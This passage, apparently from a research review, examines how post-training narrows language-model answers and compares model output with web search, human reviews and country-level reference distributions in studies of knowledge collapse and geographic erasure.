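| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | single stage | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues infer that the breadth of the training data influences when variety disappears. The reasoning line learned from only two teachers and lost most of its variety at once, which left little for preference tuning to remove. But the two lines are not independent tests of two datasets, because SFT for the instruction line began from the reasoning line's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. The instruction line's 38 percent loss is therefore what remained after a 62 percent loss and a partial recovery. The recovery is good evidence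 that new data can restore some variety.

The averages also combine tasks with very different results. The instruction line lost 49 percent of the base model's variety at SFT and 9 percent at preference tuning on story prompts, and 65 and 11 percent on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. Preference tuning caused the larger loss on news summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail* (53 percent, compared with 20 percent at SFT) and on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions (48 percent, compared with 8 percent). Much of the narrowing from preference tuning therefore occurred on tasks where agreement is less of a cultural concern. On stories and contested values, SFT reduced variety more than preference tuning did in both lines.

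The loss of variety was mainly in meaning. On the story prompts, the reasoning line's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only distinct word sequences would therefore have suggested that post-training made the stories more varied. By the Vendi score, 16 stories from the base model had the variety of about seven unrelated ones, compared with 2.6 for the final reasoning and instruction models.

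Reinforcement learning alone kept most of the variety even though Olmo's developers used no penalty for departing from the starting model, which seems to contradict the formula. The variety probably survived partly because automatic checks reward every correct answer equally, however it is worded. These models also changed little. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the final reasoning model. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The 93 percent figure is not evidence that developers could train a good assistant with reinforcement learning alone and keep its variety.

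A reasoning model might also give similar answers because it first writes out similar reasoning. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the reasoning models answer directly. They report that variety did not recover. It hardly did on stories and contested values, but their published scores show a clear exception for summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, the final model's average distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The quality of the summaries fell sharply, so some of that variety may have come from bad summaries.

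### Wrong answers removed, and right answers narrowed

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss of variety is not a concern. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of legitimate alternatives by using tasks with checkable answers. They measured the average distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If post-training only removed errors, the distance among correct answers would stay the same. These are the results for the base model and the final instruction model.

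| Task | All answers: base | All answers: final | Correct answers: base | Correct answers: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 |
| Requests with formatting rules (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 |

For school maths, the distance fell by 0.094 among all answers and by 0.061 among correct ones, so about two-thirds of the drop came from correct answers becoming more alike. The same was true of most of the drop for requests with formatting rules. For code, about nine-tenths of the drop came from the removal of programs that did not work.

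The correct-only score covers only problems that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model solves fewer problems, and presumably easier ones, so the two models' scores come from somewhat different sets of problems. The method also doesn't work for stories or contested questions, which have no answer key. The AI judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, so some of the lost variety may have been incoherence, but no one has measured how much.

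### SFT or preference tuning

Most other comparisons of training stages find the largest change at SFT. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave two Olmo 3 and two Tulu 3 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request. The table shows the mean cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request.

| Model | After SFT | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
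|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the models had already converged after SFT and that later stages increased the convergence only modestly. That fairly describes Olmo, but in Tulu preference tuning cut the average distance between answers by about a third, from 0.294 to 0.198 in the smaller model. They left base models out of this comparison because base models need specially written prompts to answer coherently. The scores therefore don't measure how much of the similarity after SFT came from SFT itself. The requests with the most uniform answers were nearly the same at every stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between successive stages.

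*The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes more of the convergence to preference tuning. It compares a Mistral base model with its SFT version and with Zephyr, which adds preference tuning. Each model answered 200 questions ten times, and the analysis grouped answers with overlapping wording. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after preference tuning, so the two stages reduced it by nearly equal amounts. The evidence for a larger effect from preference tuning is the number of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group, which rose from zero to three (1.5 percent) after SFT and to eight (4 percent) after preference tuning.

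For the census, Parikh gave the same one-word prompts to checkpoints of three open models and compared their answers with those of the 105 released models. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 gave the released models' most common answer 23 percent of the time as a base model, 54 percent after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and 57 to 58 percent after the later stages. The smaller Olmo's rate rose from 25 percent to 37 percent after SFT and about 42 percent after the later stages. Tulu's rate rose from 5 percent to 22 percent after SFT, then fell to 18 percent.

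Base models often fail to answer such prompts, which makes the increase in convergence from base model to SFT look larger than it is. Parikh therefore also directly measured the probabilities the models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 percent of the categories, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. SFT did not raise that share and left the order of preference largely intact. In the largest Olmo model, however, it raised the average probability of the most common answer, relative to the other candidates, from 0.44 to 0.58.

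"Serendipity" followed a different course. The largest Olmo base model never chose it in about 200 requests to pick a word. It became the most common answer after SFT, at 14 percent, then fell to 7 percent after preference tuning and 2 percent after reinforcement learning. Only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word. In some of them, a simulated software tool returns random words, most often "serendipity" (21 times). These examples are a plausible source of the preference, but Parikh found only a correlation. The final Olmo model's rate is also far below the 46 percent among released models, so commercial training must differ in some way that these checkpoints do not show.

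### The planted metaphors

Besides comparing checkpoints, Fortier and colleagues changed the SFT data. They started with the base model Llama 3.1 8B and 950 general examples of requests and answers that didn't involve metaphors. They added 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None concerned the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and none used the images that later became common for those topics.

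After this training, the model wrote 100 metaphors per topic. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its images for hope varied more. On average, the most common image for a topic made up 39 percent of the answers. The model had learned a sentence pattern from the examples, so its preference for particular images must have come from earlier training.

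The next test was whether a single example could change which image the model used most. Separate training runs each added one metaphor per topic, using either the most common image, the second most common, the sixth most common, or a food that had never appeared in the model's output. One food example compared time to a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon. The test used the same request as the added example, so the model could have just repeated that example.

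The planted example worked only when the model already favoured the image. The most common image rose to between 48 and 92 percent of answers, depending on the topic, with an average of 69 percent, while the sixth most common stayed between 1 and 12 percent. The model never used the food images and still described time as a river in 48 percent of its metaphors. Updating all the model's parameters instead of a small added set gave the same result for the foods. Training passed over the dataset 14 times, so the model saw the planted example 14 times, which makes the result stronger than "one example" suggests.

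When Fortier and colleagues repeated the sandwich metaphor example in the training set, the model began to use the metaphor only after five to seven copies. Seven copies are still under 1 percent of a training set of about a thousand examples. This result shows that SFT can introduce an unlikely answer, although it needs more examples to do so than to strengthen a likely one. Their conclusion that SFT data can amplify convergence but not introduce it is therefore too strong.

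### Base models that answer like assistants

If the favourites already exist in the base model, the right prompt should bring them out without post-training. Fortier and colleagues tried three prompts on the base versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3. The plain prompt introduced a metaphor about the topic and left the sentence unfinished. The second gave three well-known metaphors first, and the third began with an assistant's cheerful offer of help.

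Under the plain prompt, Llama's metaphors for time were as different as a rubber band and a worm. After the assistant-style opening, 87 percent of them were rivers. With the same opening, 85 percent of Olmo's metaphors for time and 76 percent of Qwen's were thieves. Across the five topics, this opening produced the most uniform answers in all three models.

The favourites also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt gave three conventional metaphors as examples, 82 percent of Llama's metaphors for time were rivers. With three less familiar examples, the river's share fell to 27 percent and 26 other images appeared. The base Llama model's most common image under the assistant-style prompt remained the most common after SFT for time and doubt, but not for the other three topics. For language, the most common image changed from a bridge to a map.

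Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, explain the convergence by treating the base model as a mixture of many distributions, any of which a prompt can call up. They gave models 15 tasks that call for a random choice, such as picking a digit, and introduced each task with 100 different phrases, such as a playful drum roll before a lucky number or a sober reference to calculations. The base models' preferences varied greatly with the phrase. After supervised fine-tuning, the model produced nearly the same distribution whatever the phrase, and it closely matched one the base model had produced for a particular phrase. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability on the options that were already common in that distribution.

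In this account, SFT removes variety between differently worded requests as well as between repeated answers, so people would gain little from phrasing a question in their own way. The evidence is strongest for small sets of options. For random colours and metaphors about time, none of the 100 phrases made the base model's distribution of answers match the trained model's. Samanta and colleagues also chose the matching phrase after seeing the trained model's answers, so their result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the match.

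### Why different companies' models agree

Narrowing each model's range of answers makes different companies' models converge only if they share favourites or acquire them from a common source. Suppose two models each answer "river" 40 percent of the time, and "thief" and "tide" 30 percent each, so that they agree 34 percent of the time. If preference tuning raises "river" to 83 percent in both, agreement rises to 70 percent. But if one model starts with a slight preference for "river" and the other for "thief", the same narrowing reduces their agreement from 33 percent to 15.

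Pretraining on similar text could supply shared favourites. Parikh tested probabilities and found such favourites in every base model he examined. In Fortier and colleagues' test with the assistant-style prompt, all three base models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but they differed on nostalgia and hope. Samanta and colleagues found that a distribution in Olmo 2's base model could predict the one Tulu 3 settled on after SFT, although different developers had pretrained the two models. Nobody has yet explained how pretraining selects the favourites. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the training text could not predict the favourites, as with the one-word answers.

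Models may also converge because they are trained on each other's output. Olmo's reasoning models were trained on output from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and its instruction models partly on output from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This can spread a widely copied model's habits to several others, even if their pretraining text has little in common. Newer pretraining text may also contain chatbot conversations, so a recent base model could have picked up a preference from an earlier assistant. Fortier and colleagues suggest this may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other base models to converge.

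Similar rewards could add to the effect. If raters everywhere prefer familiar answers, preference tuning will make each model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often, and this will increase agreement wherever models share those answers.

### Whether the data cause the collapse or reveal it

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the loss of variety, while Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training reveals convergence that was already there. These conclusions are mostly compatible because the two groups studied different questions. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety remains, and Fortier and colleagues mainly investigated which answer dominates. A base model could favour one answer, such as the river, and the post-training data could then determine whether it makes up 40 or 90 percent of the answers. The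 two DeepSeek models fit this description. Both descend from the same base model, but one gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 census categories and the other did so in only 7.

Researchers disagree about whether more varied SFT data would help. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to draw examples from more sources. Fortier and colleagues doubt that diversifying the data would solve the problem directly. Their experiment is weak evidence for that doubt, because they planted one image at a time and never gave the model a wide range of answers to the same request. Skobelev and colleagues trained models on a wide range of answers to survey questions, and the models' variety moved to the human level. But they tested the models on the same surveys they used for training, so their result does not show that variety learned on some requests carries over to others.

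Parikh proposes a small test of the role of data, which is to train an open base model with and without the synthetic examples that contain "serendipity". If the word became common only with those examples, they would be the cause. The test would still not show whether SFT introduced the word or amplified it. The base model produced no occurrences in about 200 answers, but this is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5 percent, so it may already have produced the word at a low rate.

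A fuller experiment would vary the base model and the data separately. Researchers would build two SFT datasets with the same requests, format, length and number of examples. One model would write all the answers in the first set, and many people and models would write those in the second. Researchers would train several base models on each set, including one whose pretraining text predates chatbots, and test them on requests that appear in neither set. If the second set produced more variety on the new requests, the data would be a cause of the collapse and a practical target for attempts to restore variety. If both sets produced the same favourite answers in the same proportions, Fortier and colleagues' account would be right. The existing evidence makes a mixed result more likely, in which the answers a model favours depend largely on the base model, and how much those answers dominate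 depends on the SFT data.

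## Model answers compared with the sources they draw on

A base model is a good baseline for measuring how post-training changes answers, but few people would use one instead of a chatbot. They would search the web or read what other people have written. For questions about the world, the loss that matters is a drop in the number of different facts, topics and opinions that reach them.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, gave this concern its usual name, knowledge collapse. AI makes some kinds of knowledge easier to reach than others, and models tend to produce what is typical of the material they learned from. If people come to rely on them, the range of available information could narrow over time. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the term for a different process. In their economic model, people who work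 something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, and an AI that gives good personal advice weakens their reason to make the effort. MIT's Stone Center, in *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), describes the extreme case, in which society's stock of useful general knowledge gradually disappears. This loss could happen even if the AI's answers were varied, so studies that count claims in model answers are relevant only to Peterson's version.

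### How to count claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues made the largest such count in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), earlier titled *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*. They chose 155 topics, including general ones such as democracy and plastic waste, but most were people and events from 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 human-written prompts, such as a request for an essay about it. Twenty-seven models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families answered every prompt twice, once from memory and once with retrieval, in which software finds relevant web passages and adds them to the prompt. This produced 1.7 million responses.

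A language model then split the responses into about 70 million individual claims. Another model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, helped to group them. A claim joined a group if it and a claim already there implied each other. Comparing embeddings would have been too coarse for this, since the sentence "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with its denial.

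Wright and colleagues measured variety by the effective number of claims per topic. Because small samples understate this number most for the most varied source, they estimated each sample's coverage, the probability that one more claim would fall into a group already seen:

*V* = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂],

where *n* is the number of claims, *f*₁ the number of groups with one claim and *f*₂ the number with two. If 1,000 claims include 200 that appear once and 100 groups of two, coverage is about 80 percent. They cut the better-covered samples down until all the models had equal coverage on a topic.

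The web baseline was the full text of up to 40 top Google results for each topic's name. Those pages had much lower coverage than the models' answers, so the true gap is larger than the reported one.

### Every model fell short of a web search

| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Typical model, from memory | 940 |
| Typical model, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
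| Google results | 3,110 |

Each of the 27 models gave answers that were less varied than the search results. The search results were 19 percent more varied than GPT-5's answers and more than three times as varied as those of a typical model answering from memory.

Larger models produced less varied claims. Compared with medium-sized models, those with up to 8 billion parameters produced about 219 more effective claims per topic, and those with 27 billion or more produced about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so return to the same material. Errors could also account for some of the small models' apparent variety. Small models generally make more mistakes, and the study did not check whether claims were true, so a wrong date counts as a new claim. Errors might also explain why models without retrieval made more varied claims about topics from Ethiopia,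 Saudi Arabia and Brazil than about those from most other countries.

Variety rose with newer releases in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5's effective number was more than five times GPT-4o's. Under Peterson's account, variety should have fallen, at least if newer models replace older ones and nothing else changes. The result is compatible with the finding by Patel and colleagues that different companies' models have grown more alike, because Wright and colleagues measured variety within each model, and a model can make more claims than its predecessor while its competitors add the same ones. When Wright and colleagues measured variety by average cosine similarity instead, most of the improvement disappeared, as did the effects of size and retrieval. They capped the length of answers but did not equalise it, so some of the rise may come from newer models writing more.

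Retrieval brought larger gains for general topics and for the United States, India, Russia, France and China. It can add only the variety that the search results contain, and across countries the gain correlated at 0.73 with the variety of the pages found. All the searches ran from the United States.

Wright and colleagues tested whose knowledge the models reproduced from memory by comparing the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language for eight countries. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none. The prompts were in English, however, so the result describes what people get when they ask in English. Someone who asks about the Gwangju uprising in Korean might get an answer closer to the Korean article.

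### Human reviews and code as the baseline

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, asked whether some attribute of a model's output, such as the sentiment of a review, varies less than the same attribute in the training data for that task. They call this narrowing generative monoculture. Companies rarely publish their training data, so Wu and colleagues used public collections that models had probably learned from.

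One source was Goodreads, where readers review books. The researchers took ten reviews of each of 742 popular books, had models write up to ten more for each book, and used a classifier to label each review positive or negative.

| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, after SFT | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, after SFT and RLHF | 82.1% |
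| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as various celebrities lowered its figure to 58.1 percent, still about twenty times the human one. Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces variety the most. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat came from different developers and were trained on different examples.

The other collection held people's solutions to programming problems. For each of 100 easy problems, Wu and colleagues compared 20 correct human programs with correct ones from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models' programs used a narrower range of algorithms and resembled each other far more closely. The models' attempts were also correct more than twice as often as people's, and their programs tended to run faster and use less memory. Programmers would want some of this narrowing, but Wu and colleagues warn that companies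 with similar code may share the same security flaws.

The same model can score differently against the Goodreads baseline and the web baseline. A model that reproduced its training text perfectly would show no generative monoculture, even if that text were one-sided. It could still offer less than a search engine, which also finds pages published after the model's training. The training-data test also depends on how well the chosen collection represents the data the model was trained on. Even the reviews generated by the base version of Llama 2 differed from Goodreads reviews in the topics they covered, which Wu and colleagues attribute to Goodreads being a small part of the training data.

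### Which topics gain and lose prominence

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tracked which proposed solutions to climate change disappear from model answers, which a count of claims cannot show. They wrote 64 versions of one request, such as asking for a one-sentence description of the best concrete action to resolve the climate crisis, and collected 50 answers to each version from 29 models. The models included base and post-trained versions from eight open families, and four recent commercial or large open models. They used GPT-5-mini to extract key terms from the 92,800 answers, then sorted the terms into 48 topics, partly by hand.

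Peter and colleagues estimated how much post-training changed the odds that an answer would mention a topic, compared with the base models. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a mention, and they report the natural logarithm of the odds after post-training divided by the odds before it. For renewable energy in the large post-trained models this was 3.8, so the odds rose by a factor of *e*^3.8, or about 45. They describe the topic as almost 50 times more likely to appear, but that is true only of the odds. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20 percent of its answers, the same change would raise the share to 92 percent, which is less than five times the original share.

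Energy efficiency also became more prominent, while nuclear power, alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches such as collective action became less so. The recent models mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more often than the earlier post-trained models did, and mentioned social and economic change even less often. Peter and colleagues see in these results a preference for technical fixes that already exists in public debate about the climate.

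The second test, on poverty and homelessness, complicates that reading. Post-training multiplied the odds of mentioning universal basic income, which is hardly a technical fix, by about 27 and the odds of mentioning retraining for workers by 11. It divided the odds of mentioning reform of landlords' practices by 22. In both tests, the favoured topics look more like the best-known answers than like answers of one political kind.

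The request probably exaggerates the losses. A model asked to name the best concrete action in one sentence has to leave out most topics, and an assistant follows such an instruction more strictly than a base model does. The result shows what models put first, and a longer answer might still mention collective action later.

### Whether the missing material was worth having

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, distinguish distributional pluralism, in which a model gives different views on different occasions, from Overton pluralism, in which one answer presents several reasonable views. They argue that longer answers provide the second kind. On 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, the base version of Llama 2 wrote 37 words on average and mostly took one side. The chat version averaged 412 words and presented both sides much more often, though its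 answers were more alike.

Lake and colleagues then looked for useful material that the chat model had dropped. On 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. The base-model answers with a lot of uncovered material were mostly unhelpful. This is good evidence that comparisons with base models count some unhelpful text as lost diversity. But the evidence comes from one small, old model, and GPT-4 may have rated unconventional answers as unhelpful because they did not read like an assistant's.

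Neither of Lake and colleagues' explanations accounts for all the narrowing. Wright and colleagues counted every claim in a long answer, so models got credit for covering several views at once. Wu and colleagues compared only correct programs, and the models' programs were still less varied. It is still unknown how many of the extra claims on the web are true and useful. The web's total may also be inflated, because the grouping method sometimes counted equivalent claims separately, and many writers probably word the same fact in more ways than one model does.

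### What someone who searches actually sees

Almost nobody reads 40 web pages about a topic. In a July 2025 Pew Research Center analysis, US users clicked on an ordinary Google result in 15 percent of visits without an AI summary and 8 percent of visits with one. Most people who search therefore see little more than titles and snippets.

In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to Google and five AI search systems. They used a language model to identify the main concepts in the AI answers and in the titles and snippets of Google's first ten results. Google's results covered 78 percent of the concepts found for a query and the AI systems covered 71 to 78 percent, so someone who reads only one screen gets about the same breadth from an AI answer as from a page of results. The first five Google results were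 usually enough to reach high coverage.

Search kept an advantage on queries that were ambiguous or had no settled answer. On the tenth of queries where the systems agreed least, Google's results typically covered 67 percent of the concepts, while its AI Overviews, the summaries above the results, covered 55 percent. Kirsten and colleagues also tested yes-or-no questions. All ten Google results took the same position on only 16 percent of these, so a reader could usually see that sources disagreed. An AI system gave one verdict, and that verdict changed for 9 to 28 percent of the questions, depending on the system and settings, when the researchers asked again within a day.

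Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, reached a less favourable result with 24,000 queries sent from 243 countries. AI answers were less varied than traditional search results in every subject category, even after the researchers paraphrased both into a common style. They measured differences in meaning using embeddings, whereas Kirsten and colleagues counted broad concepts, so AI answers may cover as many themes but differ less in what they say about them. Aral and colleagues also found that AI search links more to the most popular sites, but Kirsten and colleagues found that most AI systems cite less popular sites than Google does.

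Pew found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI summary in only 1 percent of visits, so what they read depends mostly on the summary's own selection and wording, however many sources it lists. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found on 11,000 queries that AI summaries drew disproportionately on Wikipedia and made little use of the social media posts they cited. Tentative words such as "perhaps" were 60 percent rarer in Google's AI Overviews than in answers from a GPT model without search. Aral and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who used an AI search tool asked for, and read, a narrower set of views than people who used a conventional search engine. The narrowing came partly from the users' own questions, and counting the claims in the answers would not detect that part.

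## Which countries models mention and rank highly

Counting the claims in an answer measures how much information it contains, but not which parts of the world it covers or how it portrays them. Two audits checked whether models favour rich and English-speaking countries. One measured how often language models name each country, and the other measured which of two places a ChatGPT model picks as safer, smarter or more beautiful.

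Discussions of geographic bias often conflate three findings: a model mentions a country too rarely, ranks it unfavourably, or gives nearly everyone the same answer. Each can occur without the others. A model that says "Nigeria" whenever someone asks it to name a country does not under-mention Nigeria, but its answers have no variety. Another model could mention every country in proportion to its population and still choose Germany over Nigeria whenever someone asks which has smarter people. Only the lack of variety is homogenisation; under-mention and unfavourable ranking are relevant to a different claim in the argument, that the shared answers favour dominant groups.

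### Geographical erasure

Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, studied how models complete sentences such as "I live in ...". They call it geographical erasure when a model names a country far less often than its share of a chosen reference distribution. They tested ten models: four sizes of GPT-2, three of GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX, and two open reproductions of Meta's LLaMA. All ten are old base models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still in use.

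The test uses the probability a model gives to a sentence, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Schwöbel and colleagues calculated the probability of "I live in Uganda", "I live in Canada" and so on for 127 countries by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in turn. They combined the figures for alternative names, such as "UK" and "United Kingdom", and divided each country's figure by the total for all 127 to get its share. Names made of several tokens tend to get lower probabilities, which is a weakness of the test. "Uganda" takes three tokens, and Schwöbel and colleagues cite a finding by Zhou and co-workers that this problem mostly affects poorer countries.

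The reference distribution was each country's share of English speakers, because the models had learned from English text. GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers as Canada.

A country belongs to the erasure set if its reference share is more than three times its predicted share. The erasure score adds up the shortfalls of those countries:

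ER = Σ *t* ln(*t*/*p*),

where *t* is a country's reference share, *p* is its predicted share, and the sum covers only the erasure set.

If a country has 9 percent of the English speakers but a predicted share of 2 percent, the ratio is 4.5, so the country is in the set and contributes 0.09 × ln 4.5, or about 0.135. A country with 0.5 percent of the speakers and a predicted share of 0.05 percent has a worse ratio, 10, but contributes only about 0.012. The logarithm makes the score sensitive to relative shortfalls in small countries, and the weight *t* makes shortfalls count more when they affect many people.

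The threshold of 3 has a mathematical rationale but no moral one. If the sum covered all 127 countries, it would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Three is the whole number at which the erasure score comes closest to that total. But the threshold is high enough that a country with 9 percent of the speakers and a predicted share of 3.5 percent contributes nothing to the score, despite losing more than 60 percent of its expected mentions. Schwöbel and colleagues note that a US guideline on employment discrimination would imply a threshold of 1.25. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), which applies the idea to collections of captioned images, uses 1.5.

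Schwöbel and colleagues checked that the result did not depend on one sentence. They had ChatGPT rephrase "I am from", kept 16 versions, and varied the subject, as in "My aunt lives in", to make 955 prompts. The amount of erasure varied, but every prompt produced some. When they combined the predictions from all the prompts, at least one model erased 22 of the 127 countries. All ten models erased Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. Model size made little difference, although the largest model had more than 150 times as many parameters as the smallest.

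The most likely cause is the training text. Schwöbel and colleagues counted how often each country appears in the Pile, the public text collection used to train the GPT-Neo models. GPT-NeoX had an erasure score of 0.46 when measured against countries' English-speaking populations, but only 0.08 when measured against the counts from the Pile. The Pile also scored 0.46 against the English-speaking populations. The model therefore roughly reproduced the frequencies in its training data, as a base model should. In the one-word census, by contrast, word frequency was a poor predictor of the assistants' most common answers.

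Schwöbel and colleagues also trained the smallest GPT-2 further to reduce its erasure score. On prompts not used in this training, average erasure fell from about 0.61 to less than 0.01, though the improvement was smaller when those prompts used new verbs. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by about 5 percent. Training the model to match all 127 shares, rather than only those of the erased countries, raised perplexity by almost 20 percent. Adjusting the temperature hardly helped. The further training corrected statements about where people live or come from, but Schwöbel and colleagues did not test whether the model would also mention Nigeria or Pakistan more often in news or stories.

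### Why compare mentions with population

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that researchers cannot show that an output erases something without first saying what a better output would be. They define erasure as giving something less emphasis than it would have in an alternative output that repeats an undesirable social pattern less. A claim of erasure must therefore specify six things: what is erased, where to look for it, which social or historical pattern is undesirable, what knowledge the output should reflect, what the better alternative is, and how the actual output reduces the emphasis.

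They illustrate this with a summary of a news article. The summary says that a man died in an "officer-involved shooting", but a better one would say that police officers shot and killed him. This single sentence is enough to show erasure because the article contained the missing information and critics have documented the same evasion in news reporting.

Liu and colleagues find the case for geographical erasure less clear. They ask why a model's probabilities should match the population of English speakers rather than, for example, the countries where the model's users live. They also ask whether the erasure affects Pakistan as a country or Pakistan's English speakers, whom the model treats as less typical than Canada's.

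The population figures include people who speak English as a second language, and many of them may write mostly in another language. If so, a model that perfectly predicted who writes "I live in ..." in English would give Pakistan less than its share of English speakers. The figures are also often self-reported. The analysis omits countries without figures, many of them in central Africa, so the measure cannot detect erasure in some of the places that English text probably covers least.

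*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) distinguishes bias as a departure from the world as it is from bias as a departure from the world as it ought to be. The number of English speakers in Nigeria is a fact, but the view that Nigeria should get a matching share of mentions is a judgement about fairness. That judgement is reasonable if the concern is that millions of people are missing from text that others will read and later models will learn from. It is a poor standard for whether a model has learned English text accurately, which GPT-NeoX did well.

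### The country that newer models assume

Researchers cannot see the full probabilities inside most commercial chatbots, so newer tests rely on written answers. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They asked for facts that vary by country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, without naming a country. They used 44 questions in 12 languages and collected correct answers for 49 places.

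In the 11 languages other than English, the models' replies contained the US answer 50 percent of the time on average. Some overlap is legitimate because countries can share an answer, such as a drinking age of 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. If a model had answered for a randomly chosen country where people speak the language, its answer would have matched the US one 26 percent of the time. The excess over this baseline ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

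The gap between 50 and 26 percent overstates the problem, because the 26 percent assumes one answer per question, while many replies listed several. A model that answers a Korean question with the dialling codes of Korea, the United States and Japan counts as giving the US answer. Replies that added an unnecessary American answer to a correct local one made up 17.5 percent of the total. In another 8.7 percent, the model chose an option that fits the United States over other valid ones, such as 911 for a Spanish question about the emergency number, which is wrong for Spain. The clearest failures, at 6.5 percent, replaced the local answer with the American one. For example, one model answered a French question about when the constitution was signed with the date of the US Constitution.

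Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training increased the US lean in every model family but usually made the models treat countries that share a language more evenly. Both changes probably occur because post-trained models list more answers per question. The additional answer is often the American one, but listing more answers also gives smaller countries a better chance of a mention.

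Some countries still did much better than others with the same language. In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. Mor-Lan and colleagues scored each country so that 1 means equal treatment. A country with ten times the population of another scored only about 0.19 higher on average. The same answers therefore favour large countries if the standard is equal treatment, but small countries if the standard is population, which Schwöbel and colleagues used, because a country with ten times as many people gets far fewer than ten times as many mentions.

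Neither standard is ideal for a single user, who needs the emergency number for one country. The best reply would ask where the user is or use a location supplied by the software. But supplying a location has side effects. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 100 open-ended requests unrelated to place, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Without a location, the chance that an answer named any particular country was at most 0.04 percent, or at most about eight mentions per 100 answers across the 193 countries tested. When the prompt included the user's country, the models mentioned it in 4 to 32 percent of their answers, depending on the model and on where the location appeared. For example, when told that the user was in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B compared time to a tide there.

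These results limit what can be concluded about everyday use from audits that don't give the model a user's location. Most answers to general requests name no country, so the under-mention of some countries matters mainly for requests whose answers involve countries. When a service gives the model the user's location, the answers may also name quite different countries from those in an audit.

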